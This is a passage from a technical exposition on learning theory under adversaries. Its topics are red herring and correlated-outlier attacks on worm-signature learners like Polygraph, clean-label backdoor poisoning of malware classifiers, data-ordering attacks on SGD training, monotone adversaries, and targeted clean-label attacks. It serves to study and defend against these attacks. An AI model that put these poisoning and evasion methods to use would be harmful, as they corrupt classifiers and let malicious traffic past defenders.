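The two attacks have similar results even though one causes a 100% miss rate and the other never exceeds about 33% once a signature exists. The learner deletes at least one spurious feature each time it receives a sample that its rule missed, so neither attack can make it miss many more than 400 samples. The dropped-feature attack causes its 400 misses immediately, while the randomised attack with p = 0.999 spreads about 360 over several thousand samples. Lower values of p produce fewer misses in total,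 because a missed sample often lacks several spurious features, which the learner deletes all at once. The same model gives roughly 230,000 infections for p = 0.995 and 40,000 for p = 0.900.

Slower updates would make the dropped-feature attack much worse. The adversary reveals the next omission only after the defender has distributed a new signature. If each update takes an hour and there are 400 spurious features, the worm can spread freely for at least 400 hours.

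### An attack on naive Bayes that more data does not cure

Polygraph's Bayes learner resists both red herring attacks. It estimates how common each string is in the two pools and keeps the strings that are more common in the suspicious pool. A string's score is the ratio of its two frequencies, and a request's score is the product of the scores of the strings it contains. Polygraph is described as summing the logarithms of these ratios instead, which ranks requests in the same way.

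The learner sets its threshold so that it flags no more than a chosen fraction of the innocuous pool. Spurious features that never occur in normal traffic leave this threshold unchanged and only raise the worm's score. If the learner instead set the threshold at the lowest score of any worm sample it had seen, the dropped-feature attack would work, because the next sample would have one fewer incriminating feature.

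To defeat this learner, Newsome and colleagues used spurious features that do occur in normal traffic. In their correlated-outlier attack, the adversary picks features that tend to appear together in a small share of normal requests, and puts only a random subset of them in each worm sample. The learner treats each feature as evidence of a worm, so normal requests that contain the whole set have more of this evidence than any worm sample.

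Suppose ten such features always appear together in normal traffic, in 5% of requests. Each worm sample contains three of the ten, so each feature appears in 30% of the suspicious pool and has a score of 0.3/0.05 = 6. Suppose also that the strings the exploit needs appear in every worm sample, and that the learner estimates their frequency in normal traffic as one in 10,000. Their combined score is then 10,000.

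| Request | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Worm sample | 10,000 × 6³ | about 2.2 million |
| Normal request with all ten features | 6¹⁰ | about 60 million |

A threshold below 2.2 million catches the worm but also blocks 5% of normal requests. One between 2.2 million and 60 million still blocks those requests but misses every worm, and one above 60 million lets both through. If the defender allows fewer than 5% false alarms, the learner has to choose a threshold above 60 million and misses every worm.

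The learner is called "naive" because it multiplies the scores as if features occurred independently. If they did, all ten features would appear together in about one normal request in 10 trillion, but they actually appear together in one in 20. More samples only make the estimates of 30% and 5% more precise, so the scores stay the same and the attack keeps working indefinitely.

The adversary cannot see the innocuous pool and has to guess how common the features are, but the guess need not be accurate. In the example, the attack would still work if each feature appeared in 8% of normal requests instead of 5%. The adversary could also plant the spurious features in the pool before the worm exists, by sending harmless requests that contain them and are correctly labelled as harmless. Polygraph's designers had suggested using old traffic for the pool, so that an adversary would have had to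 act before knowing the vulnerability. The adversary could still plant the features, because choosing them does not require knowing which strings the exploit will need.

Spam filters that use naive Bayes face the same problem. A spammer could add words that often occur together in job offers. The filter might then block real job offers or, if its threshold is set to protect them, let the spam through. Newsome and colleagues suggest that a careful user might hesitate to mark such messages as spam.

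### Which assumption each attack breaks

Every label in these attacks is correct, so there are no label errors to correct using the theory of random classification noise. The attacks differ in which other assumptions they violate.

PAC theory covers the randomised attack, as it does the example in the first section, because all the worm samples, including future ones, are independent draws from one distribution. By the exchangeability argument in that section, the expected miss rate is at most α/(s+1).

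The attack obeys this limit. At the adversary's best choice, p = e^(−1/s), the miss rate becomes

1 − exp(−α/(es)),

which is roughly α/(es) when s is large compared with α. With 400 features and 100 samples, the general bound is almost 4 and so guarantees nothing, while the best randomised attack achieves a miss rate of 77%. With 4,000 samples, the bound is 10% and the attack achieves at most 3.6%.

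The adversary has only chosen a bad distribution with many features. The bound is proportional to α, so doubling the number of spurious features roughly doubles the data the learner needs. The guarantee still holds, but it limits the number of samples, not the number of machines infected while the learner collects them.

The dropped-feature attack makes the test data differ from the training data. At each stage, the rule fits every sample the learner has seen and would be perfect if later samples resembled them, but the adversary ensures that the next sample differs.

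Exchangeability also fails. An attacker could send 401 worm samples, the first containing all 400 spurious features and each later one dropping one more. In this order, a learner that starts with the first sample misses the other 400. If the same samples are shuffled, the learner misses a new one only if that sample lacks more features than any it has already seen, so the expected number of misses falls to about six. The samples and labels are the same in both cases, so the difference is due to the order.

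Li and colleagues rule this out for Hamsa by assuming that the attacker does not control which worm samples the system sees, and that these are a random selection from all the worm's traffic. They argue that no system could generate good signatures without such an assumption. They suggest collecting samples from many places on the internet, which makes the selection more representative of the worm's current traffic but does not stop the attacker from changing the worm afterwards.

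Classifiers for malicious software can face a similar mismatch. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) note that security companies train on files that anyone can submit, with labels from several independent antivirus programs. Because an attacker cannot easily control those labels, the paper studies "clean-label" attacks, in which each poisoned example keeps its correct label. The attacker submits harmless files that contain a particular pattern of feature values, so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless software, and then puts the same pattern in malicious files. This attacker misleads the classifier with negative examples, whereas the worm's author misleads Polygraph with positive ones.

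The correlated-outlier attack works even if the distribution stays the same after training, because it exploits how naive Bayes chooses its rule. A rule that gave the ten spurious features no weight and considered only the strings the exploit needs would separate worms from nearly all normal traffic. Naive Bayes sets each string's weight from that string's frequency alone, rather than searching for the weights that make the fewest errors. It is therefore not an ERM, and the PAC guarantees for ERMs do not cover it.

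The theorems on malicious noise do not apply to any of these attacks, because the worm's author writes every positive example, which makes η effectively 1 among the positives. There is also no natural distribution of worm samples on which to measure the error, since the author decides what future worms will look like. Because the labels are correct, the learner can still assume that every positive example contains the strings the exploit needs, which it could not assume under malicious noise.

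### The proposed remedies

Newsome and colleagues suggest three ways forward, one of which is to use learners whose guarantees hold for any sequence of correctly labelled examples. They name Winnow, an algorithm with a proven upper limit on the number of mistakes it makes before its rule is accurate. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves that, for a broad family of signature learners, such limits cannot be arbitrarily low.

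They also recommend training on malicious samples from a source that is not itself malicious. A single worm sample without the spurious features would make the conjunction learner delete all 400 of them, and more correct samples from the adversary could not restore them. Larsen and colleagues prove that every ERM with enough random examples is similarly protected. Such a source is hard to find for a new worm, when all the copies in circulation come from its author.

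The remaining proposal is to work out which features the exploit needs instead of treating each request as a collection of strings. A system can run the vulnerable software, watch a worm take control of it and trace which parts of the request made that possible. It can then ignore spurious features, because they have no effect on the attack. It can also learn conditions that a set of strings can't express, such as how long a field must be to overflow the server's memory.

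This analysis is harder to deploy than Polygraph, which can monitor traffic at the entrance to a network without running any of the software it protects. But the analysis removes the adversary's main advantage. In the randomised attack, the learner needs more samples as the number of irrelevant features it must consider grows, and the adversary can add these with little effort. The strings that the exploit needs depend on the vulnerability, so the adversary cannot change them at will.

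## Mistake bounds when an adversary chooses the order

The learners that Newsome and colleagues recommended for use against worms come from the online model, which assumes no distribution over the examples. Littlestone (1988) set out this model in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. It has no separate training phase. In each round, the learner receives one example, predicts its label and then finds out whether the prediction was right. An adversary who knows exactly how the learner works may choose the examples and their order, but every label must agree with one fixed target in the hypothesis class. The learner's mistake bound is the largest number of wrong predictions it can make on any such sequence.

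The bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. An adversary can repeat one easy example a million times and then switch to something new.

A learner with a mistake bound can also learn from random examples. It runs until its current rule has classified a long series of fresh examples correctly. The bound limits the number of mistakes, so some rule must eventually do this, and a rule with a high error rate is unlikely to.

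### The halving algorithm and the Littlestone dimension

The halving algorithm keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and predicts by majority vote among them. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the algorithm makes at most log₂M mistakes on a class of M rules. About 10.8 million conjunctions require exactly three of 403 strings, so for that class it makes at most 23 mistakes, whatever the order of the examples. The conjunction learner of the first section can make 400 mistakes, because an adversary can reveal the 400 unneeded strings one at a time.

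The limit log₂M is sometimes far too high. In the earlier example of a network of 1,000 machines, at most one of which is infected, the 1,001 rules give a limit of 9 mistakes. But a learner that predicts "clean" until corrected makes at most one mistake, even if it never becomes certain that the network is clean.

The exact number of mistakes an adversary can force is now called the Littlestone dimension. The adversary's plan is a tree, with an example at each branching point and one branch for each label. The adversary presents the example at the top, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the other label, and repeats this with the next example. If every path through a tree of depth m fits some rule in the class, the adversary can force m mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

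These labels are all correct, even though the adversary seems to invent them as it goes. Because a deterministic learner's predictions can be computed in advance, the adversary can simulate the whole exchange, find a rule that fits every label, and make that rule the target from the start.

Littlestone also described a learner that never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of the class. For each possible label, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the rules that would remain if that label were correct, and it predicts the label with the larger value. The two sets of rules cannot both have the same dimension as the current set, because joining their trees under the current example would then give a deeper tree than that dimension allows. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

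### Thresholds on a line

The Littlestone dimension is at least as large as the VC dimension and can be much larger. Thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1. With 2^m possible thresholds, an adversary can force m mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring the answer wrong. With a million thresholds, that is about 20 mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, the adversary can keep halving the range forever, so no learner has a finite mistake bound.

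Threshold classifiers are easy to learn from random data. A learner can place its threshold at the smallest positive example so far, so that it errs only when a new example is positive and smaller than every earlier positive example. By exchangeability, the chance of this in round t is at most 1/t, so the expected number of mistakes over a million rounds is at most about 14. An adversary that can specify numbers with unlimited precision can force a mistake in every round. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, however, the halving algorithm makes at most 32 mistakes.

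*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a stream of mostly random examples into which an adversary inserts correctly labelled ones. The learner may decline to predict, but it is penalized for declining on a random example and for any wrong prediction. Earlier work showed that a learner with access to the distribution can keep its total penalty over T rounds to the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension. The paper proves that without such access the penalty can reach the order of √T, even when the VC dimension is 1. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

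When examples consist of a fixed number of yes-or-no features, every class is finite and so has a finite mistake bound. Blum notes in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* that the same classes are then learnable in the PAC and online models if computing time is unlimited. If one-way functions exist, the online model is strictly harder for fast learners.

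### Winnow

The halving algorithm would have to check 10.8 million rules for every message, whereas Littlestone's Winnow algorithm stores only one weight per string. In Winnow's version for conjunctions, each weight measures how strongly the string's absence suggests that a message is negative. All N weights start at 1. Winnow adds up the weights of the strings a message lacks and predicts "negative" if the total reaches N/2.

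The learner changes its weights only after a mistake. If it accepted a negative message, it doubles the weight of every string the message lacks, because the target must require at least one of them. If it rejected a positive message, it sets the weight of every string the message lacks to 0, because the target requires none of them.

Suppose there are eight strings, A to H, and the target is "contains A and B". The cutoff is 4.

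| Strings the message lacks | Total weight | Prediction | True label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 3 | positive | negative | A, C and D rise to 2 |
| C, D, E | 5 | negative | positive | C, D and E drop to 0 |
| A | 2 | positive | negative | A rises to 4 |
| B, F | 2 | positive | negative | B and F rise to 2 |
| B | 2 | positive | negative | B rises to 4 |
| F, G, H | 4 | negative | positive | F, G and H drop to 0 |

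After these six mistakes, A and B each have a weight of 4 and all the others have 0, so Winnow makes no further errors.

The number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of N. Each doubling step doubles the weight of at least one required string. No weight can exceed N, and nothing ever lowers the weight of a required string, so k required strings allow at most k·log₂N doubling steps. Each zeroing step removes at least N/2 from the total weight, which starts at N and rises by at most N/2 with each doubling step. Zeroing steps can therefore outnumber doubling steps by at most two. The overall limit is

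2k·log₂N + 2.

With 403 strings, three of them required, Winnow accepts at most 25 negative messages and rejects at most 27 positive ones. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 21 mistakes in total. In the outbreak model of the previous section, 27 missed worm samples would let the worm infect about 3% of vulnerable machines, compared with 33% under the dropped-feature attack on Polygraph. But Winnow may raise up to 25 false alarms, while the conjunction learner never raises any.

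This form of Winnow depends on correct labels. If one message without A is wrongly labeled positive, A's weight can be set to 0, and doubling cannot restore it. Littlestone gives a second version that divides weights instead of zeroing them, so they can recover.

### One task, four ways to set the order

Goldman, Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders*, isolated the effect of order by keeping the examples and labels the same whoever chooses the order. Their learner must predict every entry in a table of yes-or-no answers, such as which animals have which features, and it sees the correct answer after each prediction. The table has R rows and C columns, but only t types of row, and rows of the same type are identical. In a second task, the learner predicts the result of every comparison between q ranked objects.

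| Who sets the order | Mistakes on the table | Mistakes on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | at most tC + (R−t)⌊log₂t⌋ | q−1 |
| Helpful teacher | tC + (R−t)(t−1) | q−1 |
| Chance | on average, at most of order tC + Rt√H | no bound given |
| Adversary | at least tC + (R−t)⌊log₂t⌋; at most tC + R√((t−1)C) for a simple fast learner | of order q·log₂q |

H is the largest number of columns in which two rows differ. The bound for a random order omits a constant factor, so it does not establish whether a random order is better or worse than the other orders.

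Suppose a learner must predict 100 features for each of 1,000 animals, which belong to 8 types. A learner that chooses its own order works through one animal at a time. It may get all 100 features wrong for the first animal of each type. For any later animal, it predicts by majority vote among the known types that still fit, so three mistakes are enough to identify the type. It therefore makes at most 3,776 mistakes in 100,000 predictions. This bound still holds if an adversary chooses which animal comes next, as long as the learner finishes each animal before starting another.

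An adversary with full control can scatter its questions across the table, which makes it hard to tell which animals are alike. This does not matter much with unlimited computing time, because the halving algorithm still makes at most 3,776 mistakes, and some tables force 2,392 even when the learner chooses the order. The difficulty is in predicting well with limited computing time. The simple fast learner predicts by majority vote among the animals that do not contradict the current one, and it is guaranteed only to stay below about 27,000 mistakes. With three or more types, finding the fewest types that fit a partly filled table is NP-complete.

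The teacher's figure, 7,744, is higher than the learner's. To prevent the teacher and learner from using a secret code, Goldman and colleagues count mistakes for the worst learner whose predictions always fit some possible table. Li (2017) explains in *Learning Binary Relations* that this learner may side with the minority of the remaining types, so a mistake can eliminate just one type instead of half. The count is therefore the number of entries a teacher must reveal to determine the whole table, much like a teaching dimension.

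For rankings, the order matters even when computing time is unlimited. Suppose a gambler bets on all 120 games between 16 basketball teams, and the better team always wins. A gambler who chooses the order can rank one new team at a time, matching it against the teams already ranked, starting with the best, and always betting against the newcomer. The first lost bet reveals the newcomer's position, so the gambler loses at most 15 bets. If an adversary chooses the order, it can always find a game for which either result leaves at least 3/11 of the remaining rankings possible. The adversary can therefore force at least 24 losses, while a gambler using the halving algorithm loses at most 44 bets.

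### How many mistakes a worm can force

Venkataraman and colleagues used the online model to show that the red herring attacks exposed a weakness that extends beyond particular systems. In their framework, an exploit needs k strings, and the adversary hides each one among r candidates that look equally plausible to the learner, which leaves r^k possible signatures. The learner may use any kind of rule, and all its feedback is correct.

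An adversary can send a message that contains every candidate for all but one of the needed strings, and half of the candidates for the last one. The adversary can then make any prediction wrong, and the mistake rules out only half of the last string's candidates. With k strings and r candidates for each, repeating this forces about k·log₂r mistakes. A randomised learner can avoid about half of them on average by guessing.

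| Restriction on the learner | Mistakes the adversary can force | With k = 3 and r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, may err either way | k·log₂r | about 30 |
| Randomised, may err either way | half as many, on average | about 15 |
| No false positives | k(r−1) | 2,997 |
| No false negatives | r^k − 1 | 999,999,999 |

The halving algorithm matches the deterministic bound. Winnow, which would track 3,000 strings here, makes at most about 70 mistakes.

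A learner that must never block a harmless message has to require every string that might be needed, so the dropped-feature attack works on it once for each of the 2,997 spurious strings. A learner that must never miss a worm has to flag every message that contains any possible signature. The adversary can send harmless messages with one candidate for each needed string, and each message rules out only one of the billion combinations. The learner can infer much more from a worm sample, because the sample must contain all the needed strings, so any candidate it lacks is irrelevant.

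Allowing one false positive instead of none lowers the mistake bound from 2,997 to 1,998. Allowing one false negative instead of none has a much larger effect, lowering the bound from a billion to about 32,000.

These bounds assume that the learner must be right about every message an adversary might construct. In practice, a filter only has to handle worms and the harmless messages that regularly occur. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore consider ρ, the largest share of an exploit's required strings that appears together in normal traffic. For learners that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, the lower bound on mistakes becomes log r/log(1/ρ). If an exploit needs ten strings and r is 1,000, the general bound is about 100 mistakes. The new bound is about 66 when nine of the ten strings occur together in normal traffic, and about 10 when only five do. With a lower bound of 10, signature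 learning could still work against such exploits, although the bound does not prove that any learner makes so few mistakes.

All the mistake bounds assume a fixed target, truthful feedback and a learner that keeps updating. If the worm's author switches to another vulnerability, the mistake count starts again. If the feedback is false, the halving algorithm can discard the target. If the learner stops updating, an adversary can send the same misclassified message forever.

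### Reordering a neural network's training data

The order of the examples does not affect an ERM that trains on a complete dataset, because it only counts disagreements. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does depend on order. SGD adjusts the network to reduce its errors on one small batch of examples, then moves on to the next. If the batches are random, each one roughly represents the whole dataset, and their peculiarities tend to cancel out.

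In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues attacked this process without changing any example or label. They sorted the examples by loss, a measure of how wrong a network's output is. On a task with ten categories, training from low loss to high in batches of 32 reduced test accuracy by 80 percentage points, to 10.7%, little better than guessing. On another task, the same order cut test accuracy by 19 points, to 57%, but the network was still correct on 94% of its training examples, so its training accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

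The damage varied widely with the order and the task. An order that alternated between the highest-loss and lowest-loss data remaining reduced performance by 80 points on the ten-category task but by only 2 points on a third task.

Shuffling the data with random numbers that the attacker cannot influence would prevent this attack, just as shuffling turns a burst of wrong labels into ordinary noise. The attacker must therefore control the software that feeds examples to the network, and access to the stored dataset is not enough.

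## Random data with correctly labelled additions from an adversary

In the earlier attacks, the worm's author wrote every positive example, but most datasets contain at least some examples that nobody chose. Larsen and colleagues modelled this situation in January 2026. The training data starts with n random examples from a distribution. An adversary who knows the target, the hypothesis class and the distribution sees these examples and adds any number of others, all correctly labelled. The learner receives all the examples in shuffled order, without knowing which ones were random. Its error is measured on new examples from the same distribution.

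This adversary is called "monotone", a term from work on random problems in which an adversary makes only changes that look helpful. For example, when an algorithm has to find communities in a network, adding links inside a community and removing links between communities should make the task easier, but these changes can make it harder. Each correctly labelled addition to a training set also looks helpful, because it provides one more fact about the target.

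Ordinary data preparation can produce the same kind of data without anyone intending harm. For example, an engineer might notice that a dataset has few examples of a rare kind and add more. Because the engineer chose the additions after looking at the sample, the combined data are neither independent nor exchangeable.

### Why an ERM keeps its guarantee

Any rule that fits all the data also fits the n random examples. The adversary can influence which rule an ERM outputs, but cannot make it output one that a random example contradicts. The bound in the first section limits the chance that even one bad rule fits all the random examples, so it holds whichever rule the ERM outputs. For the 403-feature conjunctions, 5,700 random examples still give an error below 5% with probability 99%, even if the adversary adds a billion more.

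The same argument works for infinite classes. Larsen and colleagues conclude that every ERM still has expected error of order (d/n)log(n/d), where n is the number of random examples. The argument would fail with false labels, because the target might no longer fit the data.

### Learners that depend on exchangeability

The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, achieves the better rate of d/n on random data. To label a new input, it lists every way the class can label the training inputs and the new input together. It links two labellings if they differ on exactly one example, and directs the links to minimise the largest number leaving any labelling. If both labels for the new input fit the training data, a link joins the two corresponding labellings, and the algorithm chooses the one the link points to.

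Each link that leaves the correct labelling corresponds to one example that the algorithm would get wrong if it were the new input. In a class of VC dimension d, the links can be directed so that at most d leave any labelling. The algorithm therefore gets at most d of the n+1 examples wrong when each is withheld in turn. Because the examples are exchangeable, its expected error is at most d/(n+1).

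The additions can ruin this learner. Larsen and colleagues' construction can be illustrated with 1,000 employees who each have a laptop and a phone. At most one employee has been hacked, and both of that employee's devices are infected. The class of possible labellings has VC dimension 1. Suppose nobody has been hacked, and the learner gets a random sample of 500 laptops, drawn with repeats. The sample then misses about 606 laptops.

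When the algorithm labels one of these without additions, the "all clean" labelling has about 304 links. One is for the new laptop, and the others are for the laptops that appear exactly once in the sample. Relabelling a laptop that appears twice would change two labels, so it has no link. The best choice of directions lets at most one link leave "all clean". If the algorithm picks at random among the best choices, it wrongly calls the new laptop infected about once in 300 cases.

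The adversary now adds the phone of every employee whose laptop is in the sample, correctly labelled clean. If one of those employees had been hacked, at least two labels would change, so all of those links disappear. Only the link for the new laptop remains, and both directions are equally good. The algorithm mislabels half of the missing laptops, or about 30% of all laptops. Larsen and colleagues prove that the expected error is at least 1/4 for every large n, with a class that grows with n.

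An ERM does well on the same data because every rule in the class flags at most one employee, and so is wrong about at most one laptop in 1,000. The graph algorithm labels each new input separately, and its labels need not match any single rule in the class.

The attack requires the adversary to see the sample. If the adversary must choose the additions in advance, the random examples and the test example remain exchangeable, and the algorithm's error is again at most d/(n+1). Some of the phones chosen without seeing the sample would belong to employees whose laptops are missing from it, and a clean phone means that its owner's laptop is clean too.

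The added examples do less harm to majority-vote learners, such as the optimal learner in the first section. A simpler version splits the data into thirds, trains one rule on each, and takes a majority vote. On random data, the rules seldom make the same mistake, so the vote corrects most errors. But a monotone adversary can cause the rules to make the same mistakes, which the vote then cannot correct.

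In Larsen and colleagues' construction, random examples are drawn uniformly from about n/log(n/d) inputs. A sample of n will often miss at least d of these inputs, because random draws repeat some inputs before reaching others. The construction also includes extra inputs that are never drawn at random, one for each possible set of d missed inputs. The adversary adds a few copies of the extra input for the set that the sample missed. An ERM trained on a part of the data containing one of these copies outputs a rule that is wrong on exactly those d inputs, which is allowed because the rule fits every example in that part.

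Six copies are enough to raise the error of the vote among three rules to the order of (d/n)log(n/d), the same order as the guarantee for an ERM. The ERM used in this construction is contrived, but a modified construction gives the same result for an ERM that picks at random among all the rules that fit the data.

### The logarithm is unavoidable in the worst case

These constructions defeat particular learners, but a majority vote over every rule in the class would make no errors in any of them. Larsen and colleagues therefore left open whether some other learner could always achieve d/n.

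Mehrotra answered the question in August 2026 in *Optimal Rates for Learning with Monotone Adversaries*. According to Johny's *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026), the result shows that a rate of 1/n is always achievable when the VC dimension d is 1. For every d of 2 or more, there are classes on which no learner can do better than the order of (d/n)log(n/d), even if it is randomised or its answers do not match any rule in the class. An ERM is therefore as good as any learner in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

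The proof has the same form as Kearns and Li's construction with two targets, but uses no false labels. It takes pairs of rules that disagree on an input whose probability is of order log(n)/n. When the random sample misses that input, the adversary adds examples that are correct under both rules until the dataset would be the same whichever rule was the target. The learner can then only guess the label of the missing input, and is wrong half the time.

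Forcing the logarithmic penalty on every learner takes many additions, and their number grows rapidly with n. If the adversary can add only m examples, a learner can achieve an error of order d(m+1)/n, which avoids the logarithmic factor when m is fixed. With unlimited additions, a finite mistake bound does not guarantee that a learner can avoid the penalty. One of Mehrotra's classes has a Littlestone dimension of 2, so an online learner can make at most two mistakes on it, yet every learner still incurs the logarithmic penalty.

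### Learners that correct data cannot harm

Mehrotra's result concerns the worst classes, and the penalty does not apply to many common ones. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if its rule does not depend on the order of the data and additional correct examples never add to the set of inputs it misclassifies. The monotone adversary only adds correct examples to the random sample, so an insertion-stable learner trained on the full dataset never has higher error than if it had been trained on the random sample alone. This holds for every sample, however many examples the adversary adds and however it chooses them.

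The closure algorithm, which labels an input positive only if every rule that fits the data does, is insertion-stable. The target is one of those rules, so the algorithm's only mistakes are missed positives. An additional correct example can eliminate rules but cannot restore any, so every input the algorithm already labels positive stays positive, and the set of missed positives cannot grow.

Closure's guarantees for random data therefore apply unchanged. Using a bound of Hanneke's, Johny shows that the expected error on any intersection-closed class is below

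(21d + 34)/n,

again counting only the random examples. With 403 features this says nothing until n exceeds 8,497. The exchangeability argument in the first section gave a better bound for conjunctions with 400 irrelevant features, 400/(n+1), and that bound also survives any number of additions. With 8,000 random examples, it limits the expected error to 5%.

Many reasonable learners are not stable. The threshold learner in the section on teaching places its boundary halfway between the nearest negative and positive examples. If these are at −0.1 and 0.1, it finds the true threshold of 0 exactly. If an adversary then adds a correctly labelled positive example at 0.02, the boundary moves to −0.04 and the learner misclassifies 2% of the inputs.

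A learner that always answers "negative" is perfectly stable, so stability alone does not make a learner good. On Mehrotra's class with Littlestone dimension 2, no stable learner can achieve the 1/n rate even on random data. If one did, it would keep that rate after the additions, which Mehrotra proved impossible.

Neither the VC dimension nor the Littlestone dimension determines which classes escape. Johny compares Mehrotra's class with the class of rules that label at most two inputs positive. Both classes have VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension 2. In the second class, closure labels an input positive only if it has already seen that input labelled positive, so it can be wrong about at most two inputs, and its expected error stays below 76/n. Intervals on a line also escape, although their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Whether halfspaces escape is an open question.

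### Why this does not protect a worm filter

Polygraph's conjunction learner without its clustering step is the closure algorithm, so it is immune to correctly labelled additions. Even so, correctly labelled worm samples led it to miss most or all later worms.

The immunity guarantee compares the learned rule with the rule that the random examples alone would have produced. In the worm attacks, no positive example was random. Without positive examples, the conjunction learner produces a rule that requires every string and misses every worm, so the guarantee is only that the final rule will be no worse than this one. The guarantee holds, because each worm sample either improves Polygraph's rule or leaves it unchanged, but the worm's author can make the improvements very small.

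The guarantee also measures error on test cases from nature, but the worm's author wrote the test cases too. Suppose a defender did have 8,000 random worm samples from an honest source, and the resulting rule missed 5% of new samples from that source. The dropped-feature attack could still raise the miss rate to 100%. Each sample the defender trains on shrinks the set of worms the rule misses, but the author takes the next sample from what remains of that set.

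### Attacks aimed at one test case

An attacker may care about a single decision, such as whether a filter blocks one particular message. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) studied this goal in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*. The test case is still random, but the attacker knows it before adding correctly labelled examples and can tailor the additions to it. The clean-label attackable rate is the probability that such an attacker can make the learner fail on a random test case. It is at least as high as the ordinary error, because the attacker may add nothing.

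Two ERMs for intervals show how much the choice of rule matters. Inputs are drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the target labels either one interval or nothing as positive. One learner outputs the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples. This is the closure algorithm, so additions can only shrink its set of mistakes, and its attackable rate equals its ordinary error. By exchangeability, that error is at most 2/(n+1) on average, since the learner can mislabel a withheld example only if it is the leftmost or rightmost positive.

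The other learner outputs the longest interval that contains all the positive examples and no negative ones. Suppose every input is truly negative and the sample has negatives at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The longest gap runs from 0.6 to 1, so the learner wrongly labels 40% of inputs positive. An attacker who wants it to fail on 0.55 adds nine correctly labelled negatives in the other gaps, dividing them into pieces shorter than 0.1. The gap from 0.5 to 0.6 is now the longest, so the learner labels 0.55 positive.

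The attack reduces the learner's overall error from 40% to 10%. The guarantee for ERMs still holds, but it limits only how many inputs the learner gets wrong at once, not which ones. An attacker can make the learner misclassify any chosen input outside the training set, so the attackable rate is 100% however large the sample is.

An attacker can make an ERM fail on a test case only if the rules that fit the random sample give it different labels. For thresholds, this happens only between the largest negative example and the smallest positive example in the sample. That gap shrinks as the sample grows, so every ERM for thresholds has a low attackable rate.

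Blum and colleagues also proved that if a deterministic learner's attackable rate tends to zero under every target and distribution, its error on random data must be of order 1/n, with no logarithm in n. Their proof shows that the same bound holds for the attackable rate. A targeted attacker could cause any mistake that a monotone adversary causes, so Mehrotra's lower bound also applies to the attackable rate. Together, the two results imply that no deterministic learner can bring the attackable rate to zero on Mehrotra's class with Littlestone dimension 2.

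### Linear classifiers and the margin

For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate. Blum and colleagues' proof is simplest on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions. The target's boundary cuts the sphere in a circle. Natural examples come only from that circle and are all positive. For a test case on the circle, the attacker picks a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that point. Every other point on the second circle is truly negative, and the attacker adds n random examples from these points.

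The learner sees n positives on one circle and n negatives on the other. The positives could be the random data and the negatives an attacker's additions, or the reverse. The test case lies on both circles. It is positive in the first situation, where the target labels the whole first circle positive, and negative in the second, where the target labels the whole second circle negative. Any learner is therefore wrong half the time, however large n is.

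This attack needs test cases that lie exactly on the boundary. A margin around the boundary makes learning possible. One learner covers the space with small balls and labels each new input by a training example in the same ball. With N dimensions and margin γ, it needs about (2/γ)^N/ε examples to reduce the attackable rate to ε, ignoring smaller factors. In two dimensions, a search over boundary directions in a fixed order needs only about log(1/γ)/ε examples.

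The number of examples needed must grow exponentially with the dimension. At a margin of 1/8 and a target rate of 5%, Blum and colleagues' lower bound is about 630,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions and about four trillion in 4,000. In ordinary learning, the number needed grows only in proportion to the dimension.

A support vector machine needs at least 160,000 examples in the 2,000-dimensional case, even if the attacker can add only one example. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the training set is unlikely to contain a positive example close to a given positive test case. The attacker places a negative example just across the true boundary, closer to the test case than any positive example, and the machine labels the test case negative.

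### A limited number of additions

A general class is much easier to protect if the attacker can add at most t examples. Blum and colleagues' learner divides the data at random into 10t+1 blocks, trains a rule on each by ERM, and predicts by majority vote. The vote is wrong on a test case only if at least 5t+1 rules are wrong. The additions reach at most t blocks, so at least 4t+1 of those rules come from blocks without additions. If each of the untouched rules is accurate on average, that many of them can be wrong together on only a few test cases.

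The learner needs on the order of dt/ε examples for an attackable rate of ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and for some classes no learner can do better than dt/ε. The vote succeeds here because the blocks are small and do not overlap, so one added example affects only one rule. In the majority-vote learners that Larsen and colleagues defeated, each part contains a large share of the data, so a few copies of one example affect most of the rules.

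The block learner works equally well if the t additions have false labels, because the proof does not depend on what happens in the affected blocks. So in the worst case over classes, correct labels do not make a limited attack on one test case fundamentally easier to resist. They can still help for particular classes and learners, as they do for closure.

### Replacing examples instead of adding them

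*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) studies p-tampering attacks, in which the attacker controls each training example independently with probability p. The attacker may replace a controlled example with any other correctly labelled one. This resembles malicious noise, except that all labels are correct.

The attacker controls a randomly chosen subset of the examples, so the rest are still a random sample. With p = 0.1 and n = 10,000, about 9,000 examples remain. The bounds for ERMs and for closure then apply with 9,000 in place of 10,000, and the attacker's replacements count as correctly labelled additions.

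An attacker who chooses which examples to replace is more dangerous. According to Blum and colleagues, later work considers a test case on which the learner already has a non-negligible chance of failing because of an unlucky sample. The attacker can make that failure almost certain by replacing about √n of the n examples, up to logarithmic factors, with other correctly labelled ones. For n = 10,000, √n is 100, or 1% of the data. The number of examples of a common kind typically differs by about 100 between random samples of that size, so replacing 100 examples can be enough to turn an ordinary sample into an unlucky one.

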